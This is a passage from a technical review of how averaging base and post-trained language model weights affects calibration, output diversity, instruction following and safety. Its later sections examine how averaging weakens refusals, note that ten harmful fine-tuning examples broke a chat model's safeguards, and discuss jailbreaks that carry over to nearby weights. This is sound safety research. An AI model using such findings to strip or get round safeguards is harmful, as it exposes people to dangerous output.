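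Qwen3 4B is the exception, since STaR nearly tripled its ECE. The average in the table used λ = 0.8. At λ = 0.4, the ECE was 0.143, slightly better than with temperature scaling, but accuracy was 41.6% instead of 43.2%. The ECE rose steadily with λ, from 0.102 at λ = 0.2 to 0.191 at λ = 0.6 and 0.273 at λ = 1, much as it did for Gemma 3.

EpiCaR had a lower ECE than the averaged STaR model for the four larger models and a higher ECE for the two smallest. Its most impressive result was 0.108 for Llama 3 3B, but that model solved only 8.6% of the problems, so most of its training examples for self-evaluation ended in "no". It could therefore lower its ECE just by learning that it is usually wrong.

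AUROC helps check this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For Llama 3 3B, it was 0.562 with STaR and 0.568 with EpiCaR, which suggests that the model learned very little about which of its answers were right. For Qwen3 8B, it rose from 0.710 to 0.797, an improvement in ranking that temperature scaling is not designed to provide.

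The ranking carried over to new problems better than the ECE did. On GSM8K, which Yeom and colleagues did not use for training, EpiCaR had a higher AUROC than STaR in all six models but a worse ECE in four. For Qwen3 8B, the ECE was 0.215 with STaR and 0.364 with EpiCaR.

### Label smoothing

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, tried a simpler change to SFT. Normally, the training target gives the next token in the example a probability of 1 and every other token 0. Label smoothing takes a small share β away from the correct token and spreads it evenly over the vocabulary V:

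target for token v = (1 − β) · [v is the correct token] + β / |V|

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A model that puts all its probability on one token can no longer reach the lowest loss, so training discourages extreme confidence.

With β = 0.1 and Tulu3 as the training data, smoothing reduced the ECE of Llama 3 8B on MMLU from 0.050 to 0.012, while accuracy fell from 65.1% to 64.6%. The ECE of Mistral 7B fell from 0.096 to 0.028, and that of Gemma 2 2B from 0.341 to 0.020. The benefit depended on the training data, and with Alpaca, smoothing reduced the ECE of Llama 3 8B only from 0.113 to 0.073.

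The effect was much weaker in the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. Huang, Lu and Zeng argue that a small model with a large vocabulary has trouble concentrating its probability on one token, so it has little overconfidence to correct.

These ECEs are far below those of most averages, but the comparison is unfair because the models went through SFT only, and MMLU has four options per question while MMLU-Pro has up to ten. Huang, Lu and Zeng did not test averaging, or whether the benefit lasts through later RLHF or DPO. Like EpiCaR, label smoothing can be used only by someone who runs the training.

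### Confidence in words and in long answers

Hu and colleagues calculate ECE from the probabilities a model gives to multiple-choice options. A chatbot's users never see these probabilities. They may instead ask the model how sure it is, and post-training can affect the number it gives in reply quite differently from the underlying probabilities.

Proskurina and colleagues compared the calibration of option probabilities and stated confidence in base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three tests. They took the option with the highest probability as each model's answer, then asked the model for the probability that this answer was correct. Post-training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of the option probabilities in all nine comparisons, while the ECE of the stated confidence fell in six and rose in three.

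Results for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Easy, a school science test, show how this can happen. The model's accuracy was 82.2% both before and after post-training, but its average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%. The base model's confidence had been far below its accuracy, so the increase reduced its ECE from 0.330 to 0.085. On MMLU, the same model's stated confidence rose to 91.8%, but it answered only 68.4% of the questions correctly, and its ECE rose from 0.166 to 0.237.

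Moving the weights back towards the base model could therefore improve the calibration of a model's option probabilities but worsen the calibration of its stated confidence. This is only a possibility, because Proskurina and colleagues did not test averaged models. A developer whose product displays stated confidence should still measure the calibration of that confidence separately.

Confidence is harder to measure for long answers, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. One method is to sample several answers, group them by meaning and use the largest group's share as the confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* predicts that base models will be calibrated in this sense if they can predict from the question alone which answers they are likely to give. Step-by-step reasoning can break this condition, because the model may not be able to predict its final answer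 until it has written out the reasoning. A low ECE on option letters is therefore weak evidence that an averaged model will be well calibrated on problems that need long reasoning.

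## How the diversity of outputs changes along the path

Several samples from a model are more useful than one only if they differ, but how they should differ depends on the task. Story ideas should be good and have little in common. Predicted survey answers should match the spread of the public's answers. At least one of many attempts at a mathematics problem needs to be right. A mixing ratio that suits one of these uses may not suit the others.

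Varied wording is also a poor sign of varied content. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured both in the 7-billion-weight models of Olmo 3, an open model family. On story-writing prompts, post-training made one version's stories more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. Its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

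### Varied answers to open-ended requests

In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) show how much post-training can narrow the range of a model's answers. For each of a set of real user requests, they sampled ten answers and grouped those that meant the same thing. The base version of Llama 3 8B averaged 8.1 groups per request, and the post-trained version averaged 2.6. But a reward model scored the base model's answers 1.28 on average and the post-trained model's 7.62, which means much of the base model's variety came from poor answers.

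The grouping method comes from NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended prompts. Its distinctness score counts the different ideas among a model's answers to the same prompt, and its utility score combines novelty with quality. Ten good poems built on one idea would have a distinctness of 1, whereas ten incoherent ones might score 10 but would have little utility.

Hu and colleagues tested weight averages of the base and post-trained Gemma 3 12B on a curated subset of NoveltyBench and plotted utility against distinctness. The post-trained model repeated itself and the base model's answers were diffuse, but some averages combined high utility with varied ideas. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a plotted curve for a single model, with no numbers in the text. The utility score also rewards novelty, so an average could gain utility just by repeating itself less, even if its individual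 answers were slightly worse. A repeat of the test would be more informative if it also scored the quality of each answer separately, as Wang and colleagues did.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, give a reason to expect the best model to lie between the base and fine-tuned models. They compared a model's entropy, which is its average uncertainty about text it generates itself, with its log loss, which is the average negative log probability it gives to human text. The two should be equal, but in base models entropy was too high and kept rising as the text got longer. This was probably because one unlikely token led to further mistakes, which would make some of a base model's variety accumulated error.

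Instruction tuning lowered the entropy but raised the log loss, so the tuned models covered the range of human writing less well. In the largest models, entropy ended up too low, meaning below the log loss. Both quantities change continuously with the weights, so if entropy is above the log loss in the base model and below it in the post-trained model, the two must be equal at some λ in between. Cao and colleagues did not test weight-averaged models, so it isn't known whether the log loss at that point would be lower than the post-trained model's.

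### Matching the spread of human answers

For predicting a survey, more variety is not always better. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, built a benchmark from 20 datasets of human answers to multiple-choice questions, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. (Tiancheng Hu led both this work and the work on averaging.) A model has to predict what share of a group chose each option. The basic score is

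S = 100 · (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

Here P is the distribution of human answers, Q is the model's prediction, and U gives every option the same probability. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting an even split scores 0.

Suppose 70% of people choose one option and 30% the other. An even split is then 0.20 away from the human answers. A model that predicts 60% and 40% is 0.10 away and scores 50. A model that predicts 95% and 5% is 0.25 away and scores −25, although it correctly identified the more popular option. (The actual benchmark divides by the average distance over a whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people split evenly.)

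Hu, Baumann and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions, sorting the questions by how much people disagreed. They measured disagreement by normalized entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are evenly divided. Post-training improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank almost linearly as disagreement increased, with a correlation of −0.94, and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 when there are two options. On the most divided questions, post-training made predictions worse.

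They also tried to separate two effects of post-training on the overall score. Lower entropy in the model's predictions accounted for a loss of 1.74 points, and everything else, probably including a better understanding of the task, for a gain of 6.46.

This helps explain the result for averaged weights. Hu and colleagues report a SimBench score of 7.7 for a base model, 18.2 for its post-trained version and 20.4 for the best average of their weights. The base model predicted only slightly better than assuming an even split. A developer who went back to it for more realistic survey answers would have lost more than half of the post-trained model's score.

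An averaged model can match human answers better than either original model if one is too uncertain and the other too confident. Suppose people split 76 to 24, the base model predicts 52 to 48, and the post-trained model predicts 95 to 5. Averaging the weights approximates a geometric mix of the two predictions, which at λ = 0.5 is about 82 to 18. This differs from the human split by 0.06, compared with 0.24 for the base model and 0.19 for the post-trained model.

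That explanation may not apply here, though, because SimBench takes a base model's predictions directly from its probabilities for the options, but prompts a post-trained model to write out percentages. Averaging weights may affect written percentages differently from probabilities, as with the stated confidences in the previous section. Hu and colleagues don't say which method they used for the averaged models, or which model and mixing ratio produced the 20.4. The lead over the post-trained model is only 2.2 points, and some of it could come from picking the best of several ratios after seeing the scores.

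Which parent model does better on SimBench also varies. Post-trained models with more than 10 billion parameters generally outscored their base models, but the OLMo 2 base models outscored their post-trained versions at both 7 and 13 billion. Someone choosing λ for survey work should test it on questions that divide people about as much as the ones they want to predict, because a λ chosen on consensus questions will probably be too high for controversial ones.

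### Varied attempts at a problem

Mathematics and programming problems have answers that a person or a program can check, so a system can sample many attempts and keep one that works. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves problem x with probability ρ on each independent attempt, then

pass@k(x) = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k

Two models with similar average success rates can have very different pass@k scores. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time. With four attempts, its chance of solving each at least once is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94. Another model always solves the first problem but solves the second only 10% of the time. Its average success rate is higher, at 0.55 rather than 0.50, but its pass@4 is 1 on the first problem and 0.34 on the second, for an average of 0.67. Extra attempts can't improve its score on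 the first problem, and they usually fail on the second.

Dang and colleagues found that SFT pushes models towards the second pattern. As they trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on mathematics problems, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then fell. When they sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K problem from Gemma, the model gave fewer distinct answers and sequences of arithmetic steps as training went on. It was converging on a single solution to each problem, whether or not that solution was right.

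Averaging the late checkpoint equally with the first-epoch checkpoint largely reversed the loss. At some mixing ratios, the averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. With equal weighting, pass@1 and pass@k both kept rising as the later checkpoint was trained longer, so stopping SFT early to protect pass@k was unnecessary.

Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer. When nobody can, a system might choose the most common answer or use a reward model to pick one. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the averaged Gemma model did 5 to 7% better than the final SFT checkpoint with these methods, and the gap widened with more samples.

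Dang and colleagues also trained the models further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several sampled answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones. The averaged model reached a higher pass@1 with less data than either the early or the late checkpoint. The late checkpoint improved slowly because its samples covered too few approaches.

Their theory suggests why the starting point matters. In a simplified setting with several equally good strategies and one bad one, they proved that reinforcement learning eventually settles on a single good strategy if there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. For REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, adding the penalty preserves the good strategies' initial proportions but doesn't make them more equal.

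These are small models, and both checkpoints in each pair come from SFT, so the results don't show what happens between a base model and a full assistant. In the one larger test, on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant, pass@k grew more slowly with extra SFT but did not fall. Averaging weights still improved both pass@1 and pass@k on problems from AIME, a high-school math competition.

### Bias, variance and sampling temperature

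Dang and colleagues explain these results with a limit on the average pass@k over a set of problems:

E[pass@k] ≤ 1 − ( (E[1 − ρ])² + Var(ρ) )^(k/2)

E is the average over problems, and Var(ρ) is the variance of the success rate across problems. They call the average error rate, E[1 − ρ], the bias. Lowering the bias or the variance raises the limit. In the example above, the model with two success rates of 0.5 has a bias of 0.5 and a variance of 0, so its limit for k = 4 is 0.94. The other model has a bias of 0.45 and a variance of 0.2025, which gives a limit of 0.84, well above its actual score of 0.67. The formula is exact for k = 2 but gives only an upper limit for larger k, so a lower variance doesn't guarantee a higher score.

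During SFT, the bias fell but the variance rose, as success rates moved towards 0 on some problems and 1 on others. Averaging the checkpoints reduced both bias and variance.

An easier way to get varied samples is to raise the sampling temperature, which applies the temperature-scaling formula to every token the model generates. At a temperature of 1.5, the final Gemma checkpoint had lower variance but higher bias, because its solutions became less accurate. Higher temperatures improved pass@k, but the unaveraged model did not match the pass@k of the final averaged model at any point in training.

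One likely reason is that raising the temperature flattens the model's probabilities at every token, including those where variety isn't useful. Suppose a solution contains 50 tokens, such as digits in a sum, and the model has a 99% chance of getting each one right. It gets all 50 right about 61% of the time. If a single wrong token has the remaining 1% in each case, raising the temperature to 1.5 lowers the probability of the right token to about 95.5%, and the chance of getting all 50 right falls to about 10%.

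Averaging can be more selective, so that the model tries other solution methods more often without making more arithmetic mistakes. If the early and late checkpoints both assign 99% probability to the right digit, their geometric mix does too. But if the late checkpoint chooses one solution method 95% of the time and the early one only 60%, the mix chooses it about 84% of the time. Dang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and it works only where the early checkpoint is already reliable on routine steps.

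More careful sampling rules did not solve the problem either. Dang and colleagues tried three common rules that exclude unlikely tokens, and the best pass@4 they obtained for Gemma on GSM8K was 0.67. They estimated that trying each of the model's four most probable final answers once would give 0.83. The right answer was often among the model's most probable ones, but sampling kept producing the same wrong answer.

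Evidence from translation and summarization is similar. Sumita and colleagues compared their spliced models, part post-trained and part base, with both parents at temperatures from 0 to 2. Quality changed little up to a temperature of about 1 but fell sharply above that. For Llama 2, the spliced models gave better combinations of quality and varied meaning than adjusting the temperature of either parent did. For Qwen2.5, they only matched the base model at various temperatures. They clearly beat the post-trained Qwen model, but the plain prompts put that model at a disadvantage.

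Zhang and colleagues return a block of layers to its base weights, which, like splicing, is not averaging. Hu and colleagues give no NoveltyBench scores for the post-trained model at higher temperatures. Until someone makes that comparison, the case for averaging weights rather than raising the temperature is strongest for mathematics.

### Where post-training loses diversity

Averaging the weights of two checkpoints can restore only the diversity lost between them, so it helps to know which training stage reduces diversity. Olmo 3 can be used to study this because its developers released checkpoints from every stage. Karouzos and colleagues compared three training routes from the same base model. The Think models were trained to write out their reasoning, the Instruct models were trained to answer directly, and the RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

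For each of 15 tasks, they sampled 16 outputs per prompt and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table shows the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

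SFT reduced diversity more than any other stage on both routes that used it. Think's SFT data came from two teacher models, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this narrow source caused the steep drop. Instruct's data came from more sources, but its SFT started from the Think SFT model, so its 38-point loss is what remained after further training restored some diversity. The comparison therefore can't cleanly separate the effect of the data from the effect of retraining a model that had already lost diversity.

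These results suggest that averaging the final model with the base model would restore more diversity than averaging it with the SFT model. The Think SFT model and the final Think model both keep about 38% of the base model's diversity, so averaging them would probably restore almost none. On the Instruct route, the SFT model keeps 62% and the final model 34%. Averaging those two could recover up to 28 of the 66 points lost, assuming that the average's diversity falls between theirs. Recovering more would require the base model or an early SFT checkpoint. It is unclear how early that checkpoint would have to be, because the study doesn't show when during SFT the loss occurs. The study also doesn't test averaging in its main experiments.

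RL-Zero keeps far more diversity but is a much weaker model. Its versions solved 50 to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

Some of the lost diversity is not worth restoring, because a model also becomes less diverse when it stops making varied mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity again using only correct outputs. On IFEval, 83% of the drop remained, so most of it was a real narrowing of good answers. The share that remained was 57 to 64% in mathematics and, on two programming tests, 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. If averaging made a model's HumanEval solutions more varied, most of the added variety could therefore come from incorrect programs.

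When correct answers become less diverse, voting over several answers improves accuracy less. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. This is partly because Think had little room to improve, but the pattern also appears between models of similar accuracy. Two models each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first attempt. The one whose correct solutions were twice as diverse gained 15 points from voting, while the other gained 7.

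### Protecting diversity during training

If SFT narrows a model's outputs because its examples are narrow, a developer could try to teach the model how to answer without teaching it which topics to choose. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) does this with short tags that describe a passage's content, such as its topic, location and characters. During pretraining, the model sees tags before each passage and learns to predict both. During SFT, it sees tags before each answer but trains only on the answer, so it still chooses tags much as it learned to in pretraining. After training, it responds to a request by writing its own tags and then an answer that fits them.

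Researchers measured output diversity by asking models for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and calculating the entropy of features such as genre and location. At 2.5 billion weights, ordinary SFT reduced the ordinary base model's entropy from 8.56 to 6.88. The tagged model scored 8.30 after SFT, closing about 85% of the gap between the ordinary model's two scores. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was almost the same, at 62.3% with tags and 62.4% without.

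In a separate comparison of released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, Springer and colleagues found that larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger post-trained models generally wrote less varied ones. Large models may therefore have more lost diversity for averaging to restore, although the researchers did not test this.

The tags have to be present from pretraining onward. With ordinary pretraining and tags added only during SFT, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, closer to ordinary SFT (6.64) than to the full method (7.67). Anyone starting from an existing base model therefore can't use the method. The largest model tested was also small by current standards, and its only post-training was SFT.

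### Combining the two models as they write

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers cannot fix lost diversity at generation time alone, because stopping the Think models from writing out their reasoning did not restore it. This shows that the loss of diversity is in the post-trained weights, but a system that also has the base model can use that model's weights too.

BACo, the method of Wang and colleagues, switches between the two models token by token. In its best version, the post-trained model generates the next token if its most likely token is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the base model generates it if the base model's most likely token has a probability below a threshold, which suggests that several continuations are plausible. The post-trained model generates the remaining tokens. Raising the threshold gives more of the text to the base model, much as lowering λ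 moves an averaged model toward the base model.

Wang and colleagues compared methods by the area under their diversity-quality curves, averaged over 22 pairs of measures. BACo scored 0.403, ahead of 0.261 for the best earlier method and 0.186 for the post-trained model at different temperatures. Four expert annotators also compared BACo with the post-trained model on NoveltyBench prompts. They gave BACo's answers a higher average quality rating, 4.04 out of 5 compared with 2.83, and judged them more diverse in 79% of comparisons, though their agreement about diversity was only fair.

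On NoveltyBench, picking the model at random gave an area of 0.451, compared with 0.474 for the best switching rule, so most of the benefit came from mixing the models at all. However, random switching mainly varied the wording, and the best rule did better on measures of diversity in meaning.

This is mildly encouraging for weight averaging, which also mixes the models without a switching rule, but the main comparisons did not include it. A method that merges the two models' next-token probabilities, closely related to the logit averaging in DeRa, did poorly in those comparisons. However, Wang and colleagues report no area for that method, which suggests that they did not run it across a range of ratios.

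BACo needs both models in memory, and at high thresholds it sometimes ends an answer too early. An averaged model avoids the extra memory. A developer could test whether its outputs are much less diverse than BACo's by running both methods on the same prompts, with λ and the threshold set to give answers of equal quality.

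## How instruction following and safety fall

Moving a model's weights back towards the base model also undoes part of the intended effect of post-training. Hu and colleagues measured one such loss with IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. The prompts contain no worked examples, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets every instruction in the prompt.

The table shows the scores of their SLERP averages, in %:

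| Model | λ = 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.9 | 26.4 | 35.5 | 40.5 | 49.7 | 60.8 | 70.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 | 35.5 | 47.5 | 55.5 | 67.1 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.3 | 40.7 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22.7 | 22.4 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 26.8 | 26.6 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 20.9 | 36.0 | 39.4 | 48.4 | 45.3 | 48.2 | 58.0 |
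| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4 | 40.7 | 51.4 | 55.8 | 58.0 | 56.8 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8 | 18.9 | 23.7 | 28.8 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 73.0 |

Most of the base models score about 20%, probably because text that merely continues a prompt can accidentally meet some requirements, such as a minimum length.

For Gemma 3 12B, the IFEval score falls by less than one point at λ = 0.9. This could be chance, since IFEval has 541 prompts and a score near 77% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. At λ = 0.5, the model keeps about half of the IFEval gain from post-training, and its calibration error also falls by about half, so the trade-off between these two measures is close to linear there. The trade-off is better at λ = 0.9, where the model keeps 98% of the IFEval gain and loses a fifth of the added calibration error, although part of that improvement comes from the unexplained jump in calibration error just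 before λ = 1.

Llama 3.1 8B behaves very differently: its score drops from 73.0% to 39.2% over the same tenth of the path, losing more than half of what post-training had added. It also recovers nearly all of its calibration in that tenth. Both changes could be real, but the suspected mismatch in prompt formats could also explain them if the chat template was used only with the post-trained model. Hu and colleagues don't state which models received it.

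The DARE-TIES averages of Llama are inconclusive. Most of their reported IFEval scores, such as 28.81%, don't correspond to a whole number of the 541 prompts, so those runs must have used a different scoring rule. This may also be why the scores differ so much from the SLERP scores.

### The irregular Qwen scores

The linear averages of Qwen2.5-7B have the strangest IFEval results:

| λ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
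|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLERP | 31.6 | 35.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 | 51.4 | 53.4 | 55.8 | 58.0 | 56.8 |
| Linear | 31.1 | 23.1 | 43.3 | 27.0 | 50.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 | 36.4 | 56.9 |

The linear scores fall on two fairly smooth curves, though they seem to jump at random. At λ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, they stay within three points of SLERP. At the other ratios, they rise steadily from 23.1% to 36.4% but stay well below SLERP. The linear averages of Qwen2.5-3B also fall well below SLERP at λ = 0.6 and 0.7, scoring 29.0% and 30.3% against 42.5% and 48.4%.

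Sampling noise can't produce gaps of about 20 points on 541 prompts, and the comparison of merging methods showed that the weights are an unlikely cause. The remaining explanation is the test setup. A missing chat template or a wrong end-of-answer token could explain the gaps, because IFEval requires a complete written answer and gives the model no examples of the expected format. This is a guess, and Hu and colleagues don't comment on the pattern. Anyone who sees such jumps should compare the tokenizer and generation settings of the merged models before drawing conclusions about λ.

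### Open-ended requests

IFEval doesn't test how good an answer is. For that, İrsoy and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model picks the better of two answers to the same open-ended request. They used GPT-4o as the judge and compared each tested model's answers with those of a November 2023 preview version of GPT-4. They report the win rate, which is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins, corrected for length because such judges tend to favour long answers. Rankings by this measure have a correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two models.

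They compared each post-trained model with the average that had done best on few-shot tasks. The average lost in all 17 cases they could test, by 7.6 percentage points on average. These are some of the losses:

| Model | λ best for few-shot tasks | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.625 | −0.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.75 | −1.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.625 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.5 | −5.3 |
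| Llama 3 70B | 0.375 | −6.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.375 | −14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5 | −15.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.25 | −16.6 |

Much of the variation comes from how far each model had moved. The mean loss was 10.2 points for models whose best few-shot ratio was 0.5 or lower, and 5.2 points for the rest.

A developer can get most of the few-shot gain before reaching the few-shot optimum. İrsoy and colleagues also looked for ratios that reduced the post-trained model's win rate by no more than 1%. For Llama 2 70B, λ = 0.625 met this limit and still improved the few-shot score by 5.9%, or about 3.6 of the 5.0 points available at λ = 0.25. Llama 3 70B, also at 0.625, kept about 3.3 of its 3.8 points, and Llama 3.3 70B at 0.75 kept about 1.2 of 1.4. They picked these ratios after seeing both sets of scores, so a new test would probably show slightly worse results, but the loss in win rate is clearly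 much smaller near the post-trained end.

### Why larger models lose less at first

İrsoy and colleagues found that the win rates of many models, especially larger ones, level off before λ reaches 1. The Gemma models follow a similar pattern on IFEval. At λ = 0.8, the 4-billion-parameter model keeps 58% of the gain from post-training, the 12-billion model keeps 83% and the 27-billion model keeps 92%.

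İrsoy and colleagues didn't test an explanation, but one possibility comes from treating averaged weights as a geometric mix of the two models' outputs. At some points in an answer, a model can either respond to the request or drift into another kind of text. If the post-trained model responds with a probability of 99.9% and the base model with 30%, their mix at λ = 0.7 still responds 99% of the time. If those probabilities are 95% and 5%, the mix responds only 76% of the time. A win rate would therefore level off if large post-trained models are more likely to behave as assistants, or if large base models are already more likely to answer a request.

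Another part of the explanation may be that the win rate changes only when the judge's choice does, so answers can get slightly worse without affecting it. This would apply to models of any size, though, so it can't explain the difference between large and small ones. Other things post-training added, such as refusals, may be lost even if the win rate stays flat.

### Toxicity and hazardous knowledge

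Hu and colleagues averaged the base and fine-tuned weights of Gemma 3 12B, did the same for Qwen2.5-7B, and ran two safety tests on the results. *ToxiGen* (2022) is a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups, some of them hateful, with a human-checked test set. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A higher score is better on ToxiGen and worse on WMDP.

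| λ | Gemma ToxiGen | Gemma WMDP | Qwen ToxiGen | Qwen WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (post-trained) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

ToxiGen scores drop most steeply near the post-trained model. Between λ = 1 and 0.9, Gemma loses 28.2 points, about two thirds of its total loss, and Qwen loses 24.7, slightly more than the difference between its base and post-trained models. If these scores are taken at face value, a developer who moves the weights a tenth of the way back to the base model gives up most of the model's protection against toxic output.

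But the test probably doesn't measure toxic output, although Hu and colleagues call it a test of "generative toxicity". They ran all their evaluations with the LM Evaluation Harness, a standard program, and a copy of its *ToxiGen* page describes the task as classifying a text as hateful or not hateful. A model can be good or bad at this whether or not it writes hateful text itself.

The scores also suggest that the test uses yes-or-no questions. Gemma scores 43.2 or 43.3 from λ = 0 to 0.5, as it would if it gave nearly every statement the same label and that label was right 43.2% of the time. Always giving the opposite label would score 56.8. The Gemma averages at λ = 0.8 and 0.9, and all the Qwen averages, score not far above that, between 57.8 and 59.3. So the averaged models may mostly be giving one fixed label, with Gemma switching from one label to the other as λ rises, and only the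 post-trained models separate the two kinds of statement well.

This is an inference from the scores, and counting the labels in the models' answers would confirm or refute it. If it is right, the fall from 86.4 to 58.2 shows that the averaged Gemma model has become bad at this classification task, perhaps partly because of the prompt format. It doesn't show how much hateful text the model would produce.

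WMDP has a different problem in that it measures knowledge, not willingness to share it. All nine Gemma averages scored higher than both parents, by up to 2.4 points over the post-trained model. Six of the nine Qwen averages did too, with a maximum of 62.5, compared with 60.8 for the base model and 58.4 for the post-trained one. These increases are small but unwanted, and they resemble the gains on MMLU-Pro. If averaging helps a model answer exam questions about biology, it's not surprising that it also helps with questions about dangerous biology.

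### Is the base model a safety floor?

Hu and colleagues argue that publishing an average of the two models creates no new risk. The base model is already public, so anyone who wants a model without safety training can download it. They call it a "safety floor" and claim that any average is at least as safe as the base model.

Their own results are weak evidence against the middle step. All nine Qwen averages scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the base model on ToxiGen, and 15 of the 18 averages scored above both parents on WMDP. Each of these gaps is small, and the ToxiGen scores may mean little, but these are the only safety measurements offered for the claim.

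There is also reason to doubt the claim in principle, because a model gives a harmful answer only if it both complies with the request and is able to carry it out. A base model rarely refuses but often fails to follow the request, while a post-trained model can follow it but usually refuses. As an invented example, suppose the base model gives a useful answer to 20% of harmful requests and the post-trained model to 1%. An average of the two that refuses about half of harmful requests and can follow 60% of them would give a useful answer to about 30%, more than either parent. Nothing about averaging rules this out, though Hu and colleagues did not measure anything of this kind.

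It is easier to defend the broader conclusion that a published average adds little to what a determined person with the weights could already do, even if it is less safe than the base model in some respects. Someone with both sets of weights can make the average in a few minutes, and can remove refusals more directly. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples broke the safeguards of Llama 2's 7-billion-weight chat model.

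None of this helps a company that wants to put an averaged model behind a chatbot. Its users can't download the weights and would otherwise have been talking to the post-trained model, so the averaged model should be compared with that one. Being no worse than the base model is a very low standard for a product. Hu and colleagues warn that averaging could weaken refusals and that any average needs thorough safety testing before use.

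### Refusals along the path

The most direct test is to send harmful requests to models along the path and count the refusals. Peng and colleagues did this for Llama 2 7B and its chat version. They divided the line between the two into 20 steps and gave each model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that the model did not refuse, and used a program to identify refusals by looking for typical phrases.

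With the chat template in place, interpolated models close to the post-trained end were as safe as the post-trained model. This is much more reassuring than the ToxiGen results. It surprised Peng and colleagues, who had expected small changes in the weights to reduce safety sharply because fine-tuning removes it so easily. However, the evidence is a plotted curve for one pair of models from 2023, so it doesn't show which ratio would be safe for another model.

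The template also made even the base model appear to refuse some requests, because the model repeated parts of the safety instructions in the system prompt and the program counted these as refusals. Phrase matching can therefore make averaged models near the base model look safer than they are. Having a classifier or a person judge the whole answer would avoid this mistake.

Peng and colleagues changed the weights of four chat models in random directions. Safety stayed level for some distance, within what they call a "safety basin", and then collapsed abruptly, while general ability declined gradually from the start. The direction towards the base model isn't random, so the basin's edge could be closer or further away in that direction. Even so, the abrupt collapse is a reason not to extrapolate from one λ to another, because an average at λ = 0.8 could refuse everything it should while one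 at 0.6 doesn't.

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found a gradual change rather than such a cliff between two safety-trained models. As the weights moved from the more weakly trained model to the more strongly trained one, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) slowly became less successful, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. The change may have been smoother because both models had some protection.

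Testing an average with known jailbreaks can also make it look safer than it is. Peng and colleagues found that small changes to a chat model's weights made existing jailbreak prompts much less effective, because attackers had fitted them to the original weights. An average could pass such a test only because its weights are slightly different. They point out that an attacker could build prompts that work on several nearby models, so a fair test needs new attacks made for the average.

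### Averaging back towards an aligned parent

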